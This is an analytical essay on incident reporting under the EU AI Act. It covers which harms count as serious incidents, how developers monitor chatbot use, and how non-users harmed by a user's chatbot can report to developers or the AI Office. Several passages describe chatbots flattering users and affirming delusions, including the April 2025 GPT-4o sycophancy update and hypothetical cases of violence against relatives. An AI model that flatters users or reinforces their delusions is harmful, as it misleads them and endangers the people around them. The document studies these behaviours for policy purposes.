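Being based outside the EU does not exempt a developer from Article 55. The European Commission explains that the duties for models may apply to any company that places a model on the EU market. If a company supplies its model to a business outside the EU, and that business uses it in a product sold in the EU, the company is still the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. These rules determine who has to report, but the killing in Ohio raises the separate question of which events they have to report.

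For high-risk systems, the reporting duty in Article 73 fairly clearly presupposes that the incident occurred in a member state, since the European Commission says reports normally go to the member state where it occurred. Article 55 has no such wording about location.

The main argument for including foreign incidents is that they provide information about the same model. The European Commission expects developers to assess systemic risks continuously throughout a model's lifecycle, and a death in Ohio may reveal a fault that could also kill someone in Lyon. Point (a) also refers to "a person", without adding "in the Union".

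A developer could argue, however, that EU lawmakers did not intend to collect reports of every death abroad. The Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, and its scope article mentions affected persons in the Union. Article 73 also lends this argument some support, because it ties incidents to member states.

The answer may depend on the kind of harm. Point (c) requires an infringement of obligations under EU law, and a purely American event will seldom infringe any. Points (a) and (d) have no such requirement. For deaths and serious injuries, the broader reading seems preferable, particularly if the model behaves the same way in the EU and the United States. Until the Commission or the Court of Justice settles the matter, a developer that wants to avoid a dispute has good reason to report these deaths and injuries.

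### Six hypothetical cases

The table applies the definition to six invented cases. In each, the harm occurs in the EU, the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, and the developer has signed the Code and knows the facts.

| Case | Serious incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot affirms a user's delusion that his mother is spying on him, and he kills her. | Probably yes | A person has died, and indirect causation is enough. The developer may dispute that agreement was an incident or malfunction. |
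| A user makes a sexual image of a real classmate. | Disputed | A single image fails the draft's "large scale" test but may meet the Code's wording. Serious psychological illness would qualify separately. |
| A chatbot falsely tells users that a named man has a fraud conviction. | Usually no | Damage to reputation is not on the list. Violence against him or grave illness would change the answer. |
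| One-sided advice leads a woman to leave her husband. | No | A separation is not a listed harm, and the advice normally breaks no obligation in EU law. |
| Automated posts flood a small website, which goes offline for three days. | Usually no | The site is not critical infrastructure and its owner can restore it. Permanent loss of data or a serious cyberattack could qualify. |
| A chatbot writes slightly cooler references for women than for equally good men. | Possible, but unlikely in practice | The scale is large, but each effect is small and it is hard to show who lost a job because of it. |

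The killing is indisputably a severe harm, but whether the chatbot led to it depends on the man's conversations with the chatbot. If he held the delusion for years and mentioned it to the chatbot once, he would probably have killed his mother anyway. If the chatbot helped him build up the delusion over several months and agreed that his mother was dangerous, a signatory would find it hard to deny a "reasonable likelihood" that the chatbot led to the killing. His intention to kill does not change this, because the malfunction is the chatbot's agreement with the delusion.

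The case of the classmate became somewhat stronger on 2 December 2026, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives as the deadline for complying with the ban on systems that lack safeguards against such images. A provider that ignores the ban infringes an obligation in EU law that plausibly protects the classmate's privacy and dignity. One image does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate, since a determined user may get around good ones. But if a simple request works for anybody, there will probably be many victims, which would meet even the draft's large-scale test.

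That test is ambiguous when applied to the false fraud conviction. EU data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so the false answer may infringe an obligation that protects a fundamental right. The chatbot might repeat the answer to thousands of employers and neighbours, but there would still be only one victim. The Commission does not explain whether "large scale" refers to the number of victims or the number of infringements, and its examples all involve groups of people.

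The flooded website resembles a real 2026 incident involving OpenAI and a wiki. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) concludes that the incident fell below the Act's threshold. Three days offline and a large hosting bill may still be a heavy loss for the owner of a small site. If the site is the owner's only income, the draft's livelihood criterion supports an argument for serious harm to property, but not a strong one when the site works again by the end of the week.

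### Harm spread over many people

The definition is poorly suited to the marriage and the references because, unlike in the other cases, the harm may be large in total even though no single instance looks serious.

One problem is severity. If one-sided advice contributes to 5,000 separations in a year, none of them is a serious incident, and the definition does not add them together. The AI Office's Code lets signatories combine similar events in one report, but only if the events are already serious incidents.

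Causation is a second obstacle, even when the harm is grave. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's most disturbed users would seriously injure a relative in an average year anyway, and that its flattering answers raise the number to 120. The chatbot has caused 20 of these injuries, but if nothing distinguishes them from the other 100, the probability that it caused any particular one is only 20 in 120, or about 17%. That is too low for the Commission's counterfactual test, which requires that the harm probably would not have occurred without the incident. The probability would exceed one half only if the chatbot more than doubled the number of injuries.

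The Code's standard of "reasonable likelihood" may be lower than one half, but nobody has fixed a figure. If 17% were enough, the developer would have to report all 120 cases to include the 20 that its chatbot caused. Conversations can help tell the cases apart, for instance if a user writes that the chatbot has convinced him to act. Without such evidence, a developer could know from its statistics that its product injures people and still have no individual case that it clearly must report.

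A gradual effect is also hard to report as an incident. Under the AI Office's Code, a report should give the start and end dates, the resulting harm, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events. "Affected group" might cover the women who received less warm references. But these women do not know that a chatbot wrote the references, each may have missed the job for other reasons, and the bias may have no clear start date.

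Classifying an incident as a "widespread infringement" affects how quickly a provider must report it, but does not extend reporting to any harm that Article 3(49) leaves out. Article 3(61) defines the term as a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states, which seems to fit diffuse harm. The European Commission gives public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples of such interests. Under the Commission's draft, a provider must report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. The concept is part of Article 73, and Article 55 does not mention it.

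*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one harmful event. Its examples come mostly from systems that react to one another, such as pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that pushed prices up without any explicit agreement. It argues that the Commission should recognise harm that arises from such interactions and from the combined effect of many events. The argument about cumulative harm also applies to chatbots, although there the small effects come from millions of separate conversations and the systems need not interact.

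The European Commission could partly achieve this without changing the Act. It already writes, in a footnote on harm to health, that the assessment of seriousness should generally take the scale and scope of the harm into account. It could extend this to a pattern of similar effects from one model, and accept statistical evidence that the model caused them. Its existing examples of discriminatory recruitment would support such a step for the references but not for the separations, because separations are not among the harms in Article 3(49), however many there are.

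A wider definition might also lead developers to stop looking for patterns of harm, because almost any product that millions of people use has small bad effects on some of them, and developers would have to report each pattern they suspected. Diffuse harm may fit better under the separate duty to assess systemic risks. Under the AI Office's Code, signatories are to consider risks to public mental health and fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks, and a risk assessment can use rates and averages instead of the event that an incident report needs.

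## Can a developer's own monitoring detect harm to non-users?

A developer's own monitoring can detect harm to a non-user if the user mentions it in a conversation, or if the developer also looks outside its own records. Monitoring is much better at showing that harm might happen than at showing that it did. The Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor their models after release but mostly lets them choose how.

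### What Measure 3.5 requires

Under Measure 3.5 of the AI Office's Code, signatories gather information mainly to judge whether a model's systemic risk is still acceptable. The information also helps them decide whether to update their Model Report, where they explain to the AI Office how they assess and reduce the model's risks.

A single assault matters for this purpose only if it reveals something about a large-scale risk. One case of a model helping a man track his former wife's phone is weak evidence of such a risk, but the same failure in thousands of conversations could be strong evidence. The separate commitment on serious incidents covers the single assault. According to the Code's introduction to that commitment, information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of the incident. Signatories therefore need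 to keep records before an incident occurs.

The measure has three requirements for the monitoring itself:

- It must gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what the model's tools and settings allow it to do.
- It must take into account eleven example methods.
- If the signatory runs its own products on the model, such as a chatbot, it must monitor the model in those products too.

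Harm to non-users falls under "effects", but a signatory could argue that the words "and/or" allow it to concentrate on the other items. "Take into account" is also weaker than "use", so a signatory could consider all eleven methods and then rely on users' ratings and its own logs. But the monitoring must also be "appropriate", so the AI Office could reasonably ask why the signatory had heard only from its users.

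Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Evaluators can use this access to test how the model answers a jealous husband, but they will not learn from it whether he harmed his wife.

### Whose experience the eleven methods capture

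The table sorts the Code's example methods by whose experience each could reveal to the developer. The Code itself does not sort them this way.

| Whose experience | Methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Users | End-user feedback; privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Non-users appear only as users describe them |
| Non-users, if the developer includes them | Reporting channels; incident reporting forms; dialogue with affected stakeholders; monitoring of forums, social media, software repositories and malware; studies with outside researchers; information on breaches of the use restrictions and on resulting incidents | The developer decides who can report, whom it consults and where it looks |
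| Neither | Bug bounties; community evaluations and leaderboards; monitoring of things outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | These methods examine the model, not its effects on anybody |

Six of the eleven methods could reach non-users, depending largely on how the developer sets them up. A frightened neighbour could submit a reporting form on a public page, but not one that requires a login. A company can search social media for victims' descriptions of harm, or only for tips on getting around its filters. The Code describes the aim of social media searches as finding "patterns of use", which suggests a search for tips.

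The method covering breaches of the use restrictions seems the most useful for deliberate misuse, because it links forbidden conduct to the incidents that follow. A developer that bans an account for stalking knows about the breach, but to learn about any resulting incident, it has to ask someone outside the conversation or wait for an outside report. Another part of the Code requires signatories to make such reporting easier.

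Logging can help people shown in generated images if it includes watermarks, which the Code suggests. A watermark is a hidden mark in a model's output. If a schoolgirl reports a fake nude image of herself to the developer, a watermark could confirm that its model generated the image, even though she has no account. Watermarks are less useful when someone reads a generated threat aloud over the phone.

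### Near misses

Signatories to the AI Office's Code do not have to report a near miss separately, but they must use it as monitoring data. They consider near misses when they list the risks a model could pose. They must also reassess their whole safety framework if near misses probably indicate that a model's systemic risk is unacceptable. Near misses with similar models also count, so developers should learn from each other's near misses.

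Developers can notice near misses more easily than completed harm. If a user describes a plan to attack his neighbour and the chatbot helps him, the conversation is in the logs, so the developer can learn from the model's failure without knowing whether the user carried out the plan.

### Analysing millions of conversations

At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing a model's use after release can support post-market monitoring. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that this information can complement tests before release and help developers assess risks. It describes the subject as how people use models and how models behave in practice, and mentions no discussion of people outside the conversation.

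No staff could read all the conversations on a popular chatbot, and most users would not want them to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses its own models to summarise conversations with Claude in bulk. The system works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Simple facts, such as the number of messages, need no model.
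2. The system converts the answers into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups similar conversations.
3. A model looks at a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map and can colour them by features such as language or growth.

If a man asks Claude to write an angry message to his former wife, an analyst would not see his message, but might see a group called "draft confrontational messages to former partners" and its size.

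Four layers protect privacy. The model must leave private details out of its answers about each conversation. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. The model must also leave private details out of the group summaries, and a final check removes any group that still contains them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no groups that revealed private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a good reason for a large developer to avoid this kind of monitoring.

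For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. In one case, they found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but taken together they showed that the accounts were an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. The ban probably helped owners of competing websites, who had no way of knowing that Claude was involved.

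Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the same method identifies patterns across many conversations and is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". It also does not cover what people do after a conversation. Their published results leave out business customers, and therefore conversations in products that other companies build on Claude.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). A Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The figure combines the two kinds of task, and most work that affects others does them no harm. But it suggests that a large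 share of ordinary chatbot use affects non-users, far more than just the conversations about quarrels and crimes.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against using the groups of conversations to measure how common a harm is. A model required to name a problem in every conversation will do so even when there is none, and its summaries tend to exaggerate. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends letting the model answer that nothing is notable, and using fixed categories for counting.

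### What conversations reveal about other people

A developer could use such a system to check whether a conversation concerns a particular person and whether the answer might lead the user to harm them. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations suggests this would work reasonably well for some harms. When Claude's answers risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. The decisions and actions that users handed over to Claude most often concerned personal relationships.

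Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. They consider these rates a lower bound, because a user may never notice the problem or may not mention it in the same conversation.

The study's first filter also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. That made sense for research on whether Claude weakens users' control over their own lives, but it excluded many of the users most likely to hurt someone. A developer using the same method to look for harm to non-users would have to keep those conversations.

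Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received more thumbs-up than average, while those in which users had acted and regretted it received far fewer. So a rating can be evidence of harm to another person if the user regrets that harm, but a man who still believes that his sister is spying on him has no reason to complain about the chatbot that agreed with him.

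The developer may also have deleted old conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study trends over a year using conversations that users had rated. If the sister complains a year later, the developer may no longer have the conversation unless her brother rated it or the company had already flagged it.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

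The best-known figures from a developer's own monitoring concern users' mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among messages, 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

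OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs it was looking for, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used them to estimate how often the signs appeared in real traffic. It said the estimates were initial and could change materially as its methods improved. When a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and OpenAI accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

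These small percentages represent many people. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. At 800 million, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The two figures cannot simply be added, because one person may show both kinds of sign, or multiplied by 52 to give a yearly total, because many of the same people may appear week after week.

The estimates are weak evidence of harm to the people around these users. They are not diagnoses, and most people who experience psychosis do not attack anyone. OpenAI's categories describe the user's own state, so a woman who believes that aircraft are following her and a man who believes that his mother is poisoning him would each count once, although only the man's belief involves someone he might harm. OpenAI's third category, emotional reliance on ChatGPT, includes attachment at the expense of real relationships.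 About 0.15% of weekly users fell into this category, but OpenAI did not estimate how many partners or children were affected.

Two figures would be more useful for assessing harm to non-users: the share of these conversations in which the user names a particular person as an enemy, and the share of those in which the user considers acting against that person. OpenAI could probably estimate both with the same method, but it would still need outside information to learn how many users did act.

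The work may nonetheless have protected some non-users. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in difficult mental-health conversations. If a chatbot stops agreeing that a user's mother is poisoning him, she may be safer too. But OpenAI did not measure what happened to anyone after these conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

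The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users shows that a developer can collect a great deal of feedback and still release a harmful change. In training, the model produces answers, the company's signals score them, and the model learns to produce more of what scores well. OpenAI added a signal based on users' ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

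OpenAI released the update because it did well in user trials. Its automated tests of behaviour also generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The expert testers did not specifically flag flattery either, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as a man who asks how to hurt his wife. They were not designed for cases where a chatbot makes a well-meaning husband angrier with his wife.

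OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users soon complained that the model had become too fawning. By Sunday OpenAI's staff had noticed too. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

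Five days is quick, but the update flattered users so heavily that they themselves disliked it. If it had flattered them a little less, they might have enjoyed it and not complained.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. The tests for flattery are probably the most valuable change for non-users, because an answer can fail them even if the user likes it.

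The company also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which seems less likely to help. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A man may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes his side against his brother.

### A rare harm among a million ratings

Average ratings can miss even a very serious problem. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week, users rate 1% of them, and 80% of those million ratings are normally thumbs-up. An update then makes the chatbot more agreeable, and in one conversation in 10 million this leads the user to seriously injure someone else. That is ten injuries a week, or about 520 a year.

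At the usual rate, the developer would receive a rating from one of these conversations about every ten weeks. Even if all ten users rated the chatbot every week and all switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by 0.001 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves it by about 0.04 points, 40 times as much. If other users like the more agreeable answers and approval rises from 80% to 81%, the developer gains 10,000 thumbs-up a week and has good reason to consider the update a success.

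A trial before release would not help much. If the new version handled 1% of conversations for a week, that would be a million conversations, with about a 90% chance that none of them led to an injury.

Searching for dangerous conversations directly would work better. Suppose an automated filter finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in every thousand of the others. It would still flag about 100,000 harmless conversations a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take just over 200 full-time reviewers. The largest developers could afford that, and a second automated filter would reduce the number of reviewers needed. But the reviewers would mostly be reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong, and even in the nine real cases they might not learn that anyone had been hurt.

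### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, often because they do not want to tell another person. If they expect someone to read these conversations, they may stop asking for help, including help to calm down. Closer monitoring also exposes non-users' private information. A conversation about a wife's depression contains her medical information, which she did not agree to share with the chatbot or the company's reviewers.

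Monitoring systems that show only summaries partly address the privacy problem, but they may protect less than they appear to. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that such systems can leak personal information despite their layered protections, and they doubt that Anthropic's 2026 privacy audit resolves this concern.

For that audit, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks with the results of the three outside studies. The team could not identify any user. Anthropic considers a deliberate attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know in advance which questions a study covers or when it collects conversations. The company also plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group.

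That last step makes sense for published research, but it would make monitoring worse at finding harm to non-users, because removing small groups removes the rare cases first. To find a man who is planning to attack his neighbour, a developer needs the detail that a privacy-preserving study removes. Anthropic's separate arrangement for safety work seems a reasonable compromise. Automated systems analyse many conversations, people review a few suspicious ones, and only a small number of staff have access. This is still surveillance, and a company that uses it should explain clearly to its users what can lead a person to read their conversations.

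Reading more conversations is hardest to justify when another source would give better information. For example, a user's neighbour who has been attacked can tell the developer what happened, when, and perhaps which words the attacker showed her on his phone. The company can then look for one conversation instead of searching through 100 million.

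## How can a non-user's report reach the developer or the regulator?

A non-user can report harm directly to the developer, and signatories to the Code of Practice have committed to making this easier. The AI Office also accepts complaints from anyone, but its public complaints tool does not cover the rules that require developers to report serious incidents. Someone who wants the AI Office to know about an injury therefore depends mainly on the developer to pass this on.

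In a hypothetical case, a woman in Ghent has a brother who talks to a leading laboratory's chatbot for months. He comes to believe that she is stealing from him, the chatbot's replies support the belief, and he attacks her. She spends a week in hospital. She has never used the chatbot, but she has photographed three screens of the conversation on her brother's phone. Even if the attack meets the definition of a serious incident and the developer has signed the Code, she still has to get her information to someone who must act on it.

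### What Measure 9.1 requires

Measure 9.1 of the AI Office's Code sets out how signatories find out about serious incidents. They must consider the example methods given for post-market monitoring, and must review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also "facilitate" the reporting of relevant information by users, companies that build on or modify the model, and "other third parties".

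The sister is one of these third parties, so a signatory must facilitate her report, though it can choose among the example methods. A signatory that offered outsiders no way to report would struggle to show that it had kept this commitment.

The Code does not define "facilitate" or prescribe a form, a published address or a response time. It also gives the person reporting no right to an acknowledgement, an answer or an explanation if the developer decides to do nothing. A signatory could argue that its ordinary customer-support address is enough.

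The Code is more precise about business partners. Under its transparency chapter, signatories publish contact details that downstream providers can use to request technical information, and they normally supply that information within 14 days. The Code provides no similar contact point or deadline for a non-user whom a user has put in hospital.

Measure 9.1 also says that signatories facilitate reports to themselves "or" to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. Read literally, this might let a developer just link to the AI Office's website. That would be a poor way to comply, because none of the AI Office's three dedicated channels takes ordinary incident reports from the public. The EU has no counterpart to California's public reporting mechanism.

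The duty to review public sources could help people who have never heard of the AI Act. If a Belgian newspaper covers the attack and names the chatbot, the developer should find the article even if the sister does nothing. But the Code does not specify how often signatories must search, or in which languages. If an article mentions only an assault, signatories have nothing to search for, and the Code cannot oblige the police to send them anything. The sister could make the chatbot's link to the attack public by posting her photographs, but that would also reveal her brother's illness.

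If she writes to the developer instead, there should at least be a record of her message, because signatories keep documentation of all relevant information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. The AI Office could later ask why the developer did not report the attack, and the message may also show when the developer's reporting deadline began.

### What a developer's channel needs

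Outsiders cannot easily compare how signatories handle such messages. Signatories must be able to explain their risk-management processes to the AI Office on request, but they publish summaries of their safety frameworks only as far as systemic risk requires. The Code does not require them to publish how many reports they receive from non-users or how many they investigate.

The sister could not use a channel that requires an account, or one that requires a link to the conversation, which only her brother can create. She also should not have to decide whether the attack was a "serious incident", because lawyers still disagree about what that means. A form could instead ask what happened, when, who was hurt and why she thinks the chatbot was involved.

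What the developer can do next depends on the evidence she has.

| What the non-user has | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| A link to the conversation | Find the exact conversation |
| Photographs of the screen | Search for the wording, if it still has the conversation |
| The user's name or email address | Look for an account, although the user may have registered with other details |
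| A generated image | Check it for a watermark |
| Only the user's remark that "the chatbot agreed with me" | Very little without help from the user or the police |

The sister's photographs are fairly good evidence, but they lose value if the developer deletes old conversations on a schedule. It would make sense for the developer to preserve the conversation as soon as a plausible report arrives and decide later whether anyone should read it. Keeping a copy for a few more weeks intrudes on the brother's privacy much less than having an employee read it.

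Privacy also limits what the developer can tell her, though not how thoroughly it can investigate. Even confirming that her brother has an account would reveal something about him, and she has no general right to read his conversations. But the developer could acknowledge her message, give her a reference number and tell her when it has finished its review.

Her report may stop here if a support employee treats it as a complaint about somebody else's account and closes it, or if the developer investigates and concludes that the chatbot probably did not contribute to the attack. In either case, the Code gives her no way to appeal.

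### Reporting an incident and complaining of an infringement

If the developer does not answer, she might turn to the regulator. The official routes mostly deal with infringements, which are different from incidents.

An incident report describes a harm and how it came about, while a complaint alleges that a company has broken a rule. If a model contributes to a death, the developer must report it even if the developer has followed every rule and there is no infringement to complain about. A company can also break a rule without hurting anyone, for example if its chatbot fails to identify itself as an automated system. Help Net Security notes that chatbots have been legally required to do so since August 2026.

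The sister knows the date, her injuries and what her brother said about the chatbot, which is enough for an incident report. But she has little basis for a complaint, because the evidence of any infringement is in the developer's files. She does not know how the developer assessed the risk of reinforcing delusions, or whether it has already reported the attack.

### The AI Office's three channels

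The AI Office has a complaints tool for the public, a complaints channel for downstream providers and a whistleblower tool. They differ in who can use them and which rules they cover.

| Channel | Who can use it | Covers the model duties in Article 55? | Name required? | Where the sister's report stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Anyone | No | Yes | At the exclusion of Article 55, unless she can allege another infringement |
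| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build on another company's model | Yes | Yes | At the start, because she does not build AI systems |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | Yes | No | At the start, because she has no such connection |

#### The complaints tool

The complaints tool is based on Article 85 of the Act, which allows any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 85*). The complainant does not have to be a customer or a victim. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* mentions affected individuals, consumers, companies and public interest organisations as possible users.

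The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* covers AI systems that only the AI Office supervises, including most leading chatbots. The sister could write in Dutch and attach her photographs, and she would not need an account with the developer. She would have to give her name and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement.

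However, the European Commission tells people not to use the tool for infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Article 55 contains the duty to report serious incidents, so she is told not to use the tool for the rule that fits her case best. The high-risk rules do not help her either, because they do not yet apply and may never cover the chatbot.

She could instead allege that the chatbot broke the Act's ban on certain kinds of harmful manipulation. The tool covers that ban, but she would have to argue that agreeing with a deluded man is a manipulative technique, with only three photographs as evidence. So her complaint might pass the first check and still fail.

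The exclusion has some legal logic. Article 85 concerns market surveillance authorities, which supervise systems, while the Commission supervises models under a separate part of the Act. That part gives only downstream providers an express right to complain. But Article 85 refers to any infringement of the Act and makes no exception for models. For most leading chatbots, the AI Office supervises both the model and the system, so the distinction will make little sense to people outside the EU institutions.

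The AI Office could reduce the problem without a change in the law. Article 89 of the Act allows it to take the necessary actions to monitor whether model developers comply. It could therefore forward a misdirected complaint to its staff who supervise the model and treat it as information about a possible incident. The Commission has not promised to do this.

A complainant receives a reference number, and the AI Office tells her if the complaint falls outside its remit. It may also refer the complaint to a national authority if she consents. The Commission's description of the tool includes no deadline for a decision and no commitment to tell her the result.

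A complaint within the tool's scope can still have considerable effect. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, the AI Office may demand information, inspect premises and order a company to retain data after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. A retention order could be especially valuable in a case like the sister's, because it could save a conversation that the developer would otherwise delete. But the AI Office may collect such information only to enforce the Act, so the sister could not use a complaint to gather evidence for a lawsuit against the developer.

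A national authority that asks the AI Office to look into a chatbot has stronger rights than a private complainant. Under EU law, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it will not. If it acts, it must keep the authority informed. A relative might therefore do better by persuading a national authority to take up her case, although the authority also needs well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement.

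That route may not work in Ghent. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report from 2 December 2026, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators under the Act. Eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

#### The downstream providers' channel

Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about breaches of the duties that the public tool excludes. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) expressly covers the duty to report serious incidents. The company must show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, explain the alleged infringement and email a signed form.

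If the brother had used a start-up's companion app built on the laboratory's model, the sister could ask the start-up to complain that the laboratory had not reported the attack. The start-up would need good grounds to believe this, and it would be accusing a supplier on which its whole product may depend.

The complaint would not be anonymous. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026), the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after it closes the file, and the company complained about can get access to the file to defend itself. PPC Land, a marketing news site, expects this to affect how often companies use the channel. The Commission also asks complainants to leave out other people's personal data unless it is strictly necessary. A complaint about the attack would probably need some details about the sister and her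 brother, but the start-up should not attach everything she sent.

#### The whistleblower tool

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, and its secure inbox lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it.

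Being related to a user is not a professional connection. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, which protects people from retaliation, likewise covers those who learned of a breach in a work-related context. It would not cover the sister even if she owned a few of the developer's shares, because she learned about the attack through her family.

The tool could still help her indirectly. If a customer support employee discovers that the company deletes relatives' messages unread, he or she can report the practice anonymously to the AI Office and explain why it may breach the duty to keep track of serious incidents. The employee probably knows more about the infringement than any relative could, but may know nothing about the attack in Ghent.

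### The ban on generated sexual images

People shown in sexual images have a better route than the sister because they can cite a ban in the Act when they complain. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

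The ban can also cover a general chatbot that lacks adequate safeguards against such images. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* explains that individuals and organisations can complain to the competent authorities or go directly to court. The complaints tool is available if the AI Office supervises the system. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaching the duties for models.

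Suppose a classmate uses a leading laboratory's chatbot to make a nude image of a schoolgirl. Her parents can complain to the AI Office about the missing safeguards even if they have never used the chatbot. They do not have to show that the image made her ill or that it meets the definition of a serious incident.

The European Union's ban, however, excludes realistic, partially nude images that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. One of the scandals behind the ban involved users of the platform X making fake images of real people with the chatbot Grok. According to UA.News, these included images of the Swedish deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban would apparently not cover such images.

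The ban also applies mainly to companies. The ban on using such systems covers deployers, and a pupil who makes an image at home for private reasons is not one. Criminal law may apply to the pupil instead.

Critics worry that the rules place too much of the burden on victims. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports that Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that requiring the victim to be identifiable raises the threshold for protection. The researcher Silvia Semenzin argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent.

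These objections have some force, especially if an image shows only part of a face. But a complainant under Article 85 needs only grounds to consider that there has been an infringement, and she can usually say whether she is the person in the picture and whether she agreed to it.

It is probably harder to identify the system that made the image and to show that the result is reproducible. The schoolgirl may have received the image through a group chat, with no indication of its origin. Her parents could not safely test the suspected chatbot, because generating another sexual image of a child may be a crime. The authorities are better placed to test it, because the European Union leaves room for authorised testing where national law provides a defence. A complaint should therefore be enough to prompt a test, without proof from the family.

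The ban may also do more than the Code to make developers open a reporting channel, because it requires them to correct "reported misuse", which they can hardly do if nobody can report it. The European Union lists notice-and-action mechanisms, through which people report material and the company responds, among the possible safeguards. It does not require them in every case, but they seem the obvious choice for a company that runs its own chatbot. The ban applies even to small developers and those that have refused to sign the Code. For openly released models, the corrections need only be reasonable given how the maker distributes the model, and the maker may have no control over copies on other people's computers.

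It is too early to know how well these complaints will work. UA.News cites research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation which found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. The same day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the availability of such apps. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

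### False, malicious and unverifiable reports

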